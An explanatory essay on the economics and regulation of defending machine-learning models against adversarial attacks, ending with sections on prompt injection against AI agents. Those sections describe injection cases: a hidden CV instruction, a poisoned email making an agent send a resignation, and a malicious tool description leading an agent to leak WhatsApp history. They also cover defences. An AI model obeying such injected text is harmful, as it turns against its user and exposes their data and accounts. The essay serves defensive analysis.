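Someone who wants a car to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign could design a sticker for the sign, or could break into the car's software and swap the two labels. Schneier (2020), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, argues that swapping the labels is far easier and would work even on a robust model. He compares machine learning to cryptography, where researchers have broken many ciphers mathematically but real attackers usually exploit flaws in the surrounding software.

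Raff and colleagues give similar examples. An attacker who wants to change a cancer diagnosis can edit the patient's record instead of the scan. Malware authors can hide a program's contents with widely available "packing" tools. Raff's group also cites a test in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

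Attackers may also find it easier to use a cruder attack on the same model, such as blurring the logos on phishing pages. Evtimov and colleagues found such attacks more likely than subtle ones and just as hard to stop. Standard adversarial training covers only small changes to the input, so a company that paid for it might still be vulnerable to the attacks it actually faces.

Schneier also thinks that sending inputs to a model is safer for an attacker than breaking into a computer, because the attacker uses the system as its owner intended, and that it may scale better than hacking computers one at a time. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies fix their ordinary security, their models will eventually become the easiest target. They recommend that companies plan for robustness in the long term, and that governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models start now.

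### Safeguards outside the model

For most other companies, Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper protections against evasion:

- Limit who can use the model, for example by requiring a credit card or an access key.
- Add rules written by people, which an input must also satisfy.
- Retrain the model regularly, for example every quarter, so that an attack prepared on an old version may fail on the new one.
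- Check a random sample of predictions against carefully produced labels.

Random checks also show how common attacks are. If a company checks 3,000 random predictions and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of inputs. Reviewers might not recognise every attack, but a successful one produces a wrong label, so they only have to investigate the errors.

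Evtimov and colleagues add that some inputs are harder to manipulate than others. Anyone who uploads an image to a cloud service can change every pixel, but fooling a depth sensor takes a conspicuous object that is difficult to make. The aim is to make an attack not worth attempting.

These safeguards have limits. Attackers could overcome most of the protection that retraining gave Gmail's file-type classifier. A company that sells its model inside a product can't control who studies it. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that extra checks inconvenience honest users. They based their recommendations on experience and case studies and did not measure how many attacks each safeguard would stop.

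### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues compare the costs of an ordinary and a robust model with a simple formula. A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and a successful attack costs cₐ. The group assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more errors under attack than it does otherwise. The robust model is then cheaper if

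p · cₐ · (A − z) > (1 − p) · cₙ · z

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents, and the right side is the harm its extra errors cause on ordinary inputs. (One equation in the published paper omits a factor of z, but the group's worked example is correct.) If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition becomes p > z/A. For a model with 95% accuracy that would lose 0.95 percentage points, attacks would have to make up more than 1% of inputs to meet this condition.

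No robust image classifier performs as well under attack as the formula assumes, so this example uses a less robust classifier and invented numbers. A company checks 10 million images a year. The ordinary model is 98% accurate but fails under every attack. The robust model is 94% accurate and stops 70% of attacks. An ordinary error costs $1, and a successful attack costs $100.

| Attacks per year | Share of inputs | Yearly cost, ordinary model | Yearly cost, robust model |
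|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | $300,000 | $630,000 |
| 5,700 | 0.057% | $770,000 | $770,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | $1,200,000 | $900,000 |

The robust model makes about 400,000 more ordinary errors a year, which cost $400,000. It saves an average of $70 per attack, so it becomes the better choice above about 5,700 attacks a year, or one in 1,750 images. To be 95% confident that the attack rate is below this level, the company would have to check about 5,300 random predictions without finding an attack.

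The result depends heavily on how much damage an attack does. If a successful attack costs $1, the same as an ordinary error, attacks would have to make up 5.4% of inputs before the robust model saved money. If it costs $10,000, 57 attacks a year would be enough.

Training costs also raise the threshold. If the robust model cost an extra $100,000 a year to train and run, the company would have to face about 7,100 attacks a year to justify using it. Raff and colleagues write that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. This looks too high for current methods, since other researchers estimate 3 to 30 times.

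Persistent attackers make the robust model less valuable. If each attacker can make three independent attempts, at least one will succeed 66% of the time, so the robust model stops only 34% of attackers and the threshold doubles to about 11,700 attackers a year. Locking users out after a few suspicious inputs would avoid much of this loss, so robust models and safeguards outside the model can work well together.

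The formula also assumes a fixed attack rate, but attackers respond to opportunities. If someone published a tool that fooled the company's model, attacks could rise from 1,000 to 100,000 a year before the company had trained a replacement. So even if last year's attack rate justifies using the ordinary model today, that model may not be the right choice next year.

### When other people bear the harm

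A company may not pay for all the damage an attack causes. Suppose the company in the example pays only $10 of each $100 loss, and people outside it bear the rest. The robust model then saves the company money only above about 57,000 attacks a year. Between 5,700 and 57,000 attacks, the ordinary model is cheaper for the company, but the total cost to the company and outsiders is higher.

This mismatch arises only if the company bears a smaller share of the harm from attacks than of the harm from ordinary errors. If it bore a tenth of each, the threshold would still be 5,700. A smaller share for attacks is plausible in some cases, because customers notice ordinary errors and complain, while an attack on a car may injure a pedestrian who isn't the carmaker's customer.

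In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) argues that models should be safe for the wider public as well as for those who benefit from them. In his view, decades of regulation and engineering made aircraft, car brakes and toasters safe, not the profitability of safety. Meyers also found that attackers can often generate adversarial examples quickly, while retraining a large model to resist them costs the defender much more.

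However, regulators can't simply apply the methods they use for brakes. Meyers points out that proving a system safe enough for life-and-death uses by testing its accuracy would take billions of samples. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion uses without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for ordinary conditions, because an attacker looks for inputs that the tests missed.

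### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers adversarial examples. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but probably not mail filters. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. "Where appropriate", the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples.

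The Article sets no minimum robust accuracy. A company could arguably comply through monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, much as Raff and colleagues recommend, because the Article's list includes detection and response. The law also applies to whole systems, while most research tests models on their own. Nolte and colleagues say this mismatch is a practical problem for companies that want to use research results to show compliance.

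Nolte and colleagues also point out that the AI Act uses "robustness" differently from researchers. In the AI Act, robustness concerns accidental errors and faults, while resistance to deliberate attacks falls under cybersecurity. A system certified under an older law, the EU Cybersecurity Act, counts as meeting whichever of the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements its certificate covers. But the older law defines cybersecurity more broadly, to include accidental causes, so it is unclear which definition applies.

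No one has to comply with Article 15 yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which are meant to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into specific tests. Companies that follow an approved standard are presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

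In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning gives companies and researchers common names for attacks and defences. It is voluntary guidance and does not require any level of robustness.

A good argument against stricter rules is that nobody can build an image classifier that resists all small changes to an image. A fixed target for robust accuracy would also favour defences against one kind of attack over others, and could push companies towards models that make more ordinary errors. But the current vague rules mostly leave the choice to companies, and give them little reason to spend money on robustness before an attack has caused harm.

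### Prompt injection

AI agents are the most important current test of these reasons, because companies are giving them access to email, files and payments despite a known weakness called prompt injection. An attacker places hostile instructions in content that a language model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview, which the model follows.

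A prompt injection doesn't have to be small like a perturbation, so the attacker can add whole paragraphs. The model may understand the added text correctly and still mistakenly treat it as a command instead of information. Prompt injection is therefore weaker evidence of a flawed representation than the panda image that a network classifies as a gibbon, but it may be a bigger practical problem.

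David C explains the cause through a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a website. Developers can prevent that attack by sending commands and data to the database separately, so the database never runs data as a command. A language model does not distinguish between the two, because it receives everything as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to ignore instructions there, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

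David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent is immune to it. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security organisation OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

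### The limits on agents that browse and buy

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change the agent's behaviour, according to Fortune (2025). Brave, a rival browser company, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

OpenAI then trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes a hidden instruction, sees in a simulation how the agent would respond, and revises the instruction before trying again. In one case, it found an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent to resist the attacks this model found, a form of adversarial training. Adversarial training has reduced the number of successful attacks on image classifiers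 and Go programs but has not eliminated them. OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before criminals do and to update the agent each time it finds one.

OpenAI also limited what the agent does without supervision. The agent asks for confirmation before important actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Users can run it without access to the websites where they have accounts, and OpenAI advises them to give it narrow tasks instead of broad discretion over their email. Anthropic began more cautiously in August 2025, when it gave a browser agent to 1,000 subscribers, blocked it from financial websites and made it ask before purchases.

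Confirmation helps only if the user can recognise a harmful action. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration from April 2025 in which the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to WhatsApp and to a malicious tool that looked harmless. The tool's description changed how the agent used WhatsApp, which the user had already approved. The agent then sent the user's message history to a stranger in what looked to the user like an ordinary message.

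David C recommends limiting an agent's powers with ordinary software that the model can't override. One simple rule is that an agent processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email then couldn't open private files or send money. This would block the resignation attack even if the email fooled the model. It would also make agents less useful, since many people want an agent that can read an invoice and pay it. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

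Newer models resist many more attacks, but perhaps not enough. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of those hidden in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). An attacker can email 24 hidden attempts for almost nothing. If each had an independent 2.87% chance of success, the attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker might do better than the test attacks.

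Some of the resulting losses will fall on the organisations that deploy agents. Mick McNeil, the head of Deliverance AI, said that no vendor could honestly promise to catch every injection (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). McNeil has an interest in leaving responsibility with his customers, but a bank that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a strong reason to restrict what the agent can do.

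### Sound judgment or lack of attackers

The case for having tolerated vulnerable models is strongest for image classifiers. Surveys and incident records contain very few gradient-based attacks, and a robust model would have made more errors in everyday use while offering little protection against cruder attacks. The money was probably better spent on ordinary security. Google also added a defence to Gmail after researchers had demonstrated a practical attack, which shows that a company can respond to a specific threat.

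Many companies were probably right to use an ordinary model, but few practitioners monitor their models for attacks, so most companies could not know whether attacks were rare enough to make it a better choice than a robust one. They were relying on attackers' lack of interest without checking whether it would last.

David C fears that language models will bring a wave of attacks like the one SQL injection caused, now that companies are building the models into most of their software. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but attacks didn't peak until around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. Safer methods became standard only after a decade of breaches.

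Attackers seem to be becoming more interested. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point reported that its detections of hidden instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. That would be about 17 times the rate at which the robust model becomes the better choice in the invented example above. However, Check Point sells protection against such attacks, some of the increase may come from better detection, and the figure counts detected attempts rather than successful attacks.

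The reasons for tolerating vulnerable image classifiers are much weaker for agents, which are easier to attack and more rewarding targets. The low number of past attacks on classifiers is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks agents will face. SQL injection declined once developers adopted a complete fix, but prompt injection has no such fix, so companies can't count on repairing their agents after a wave of attacks begins. Restricting what an agent can do before giving it access to anything valuable is more dependable.
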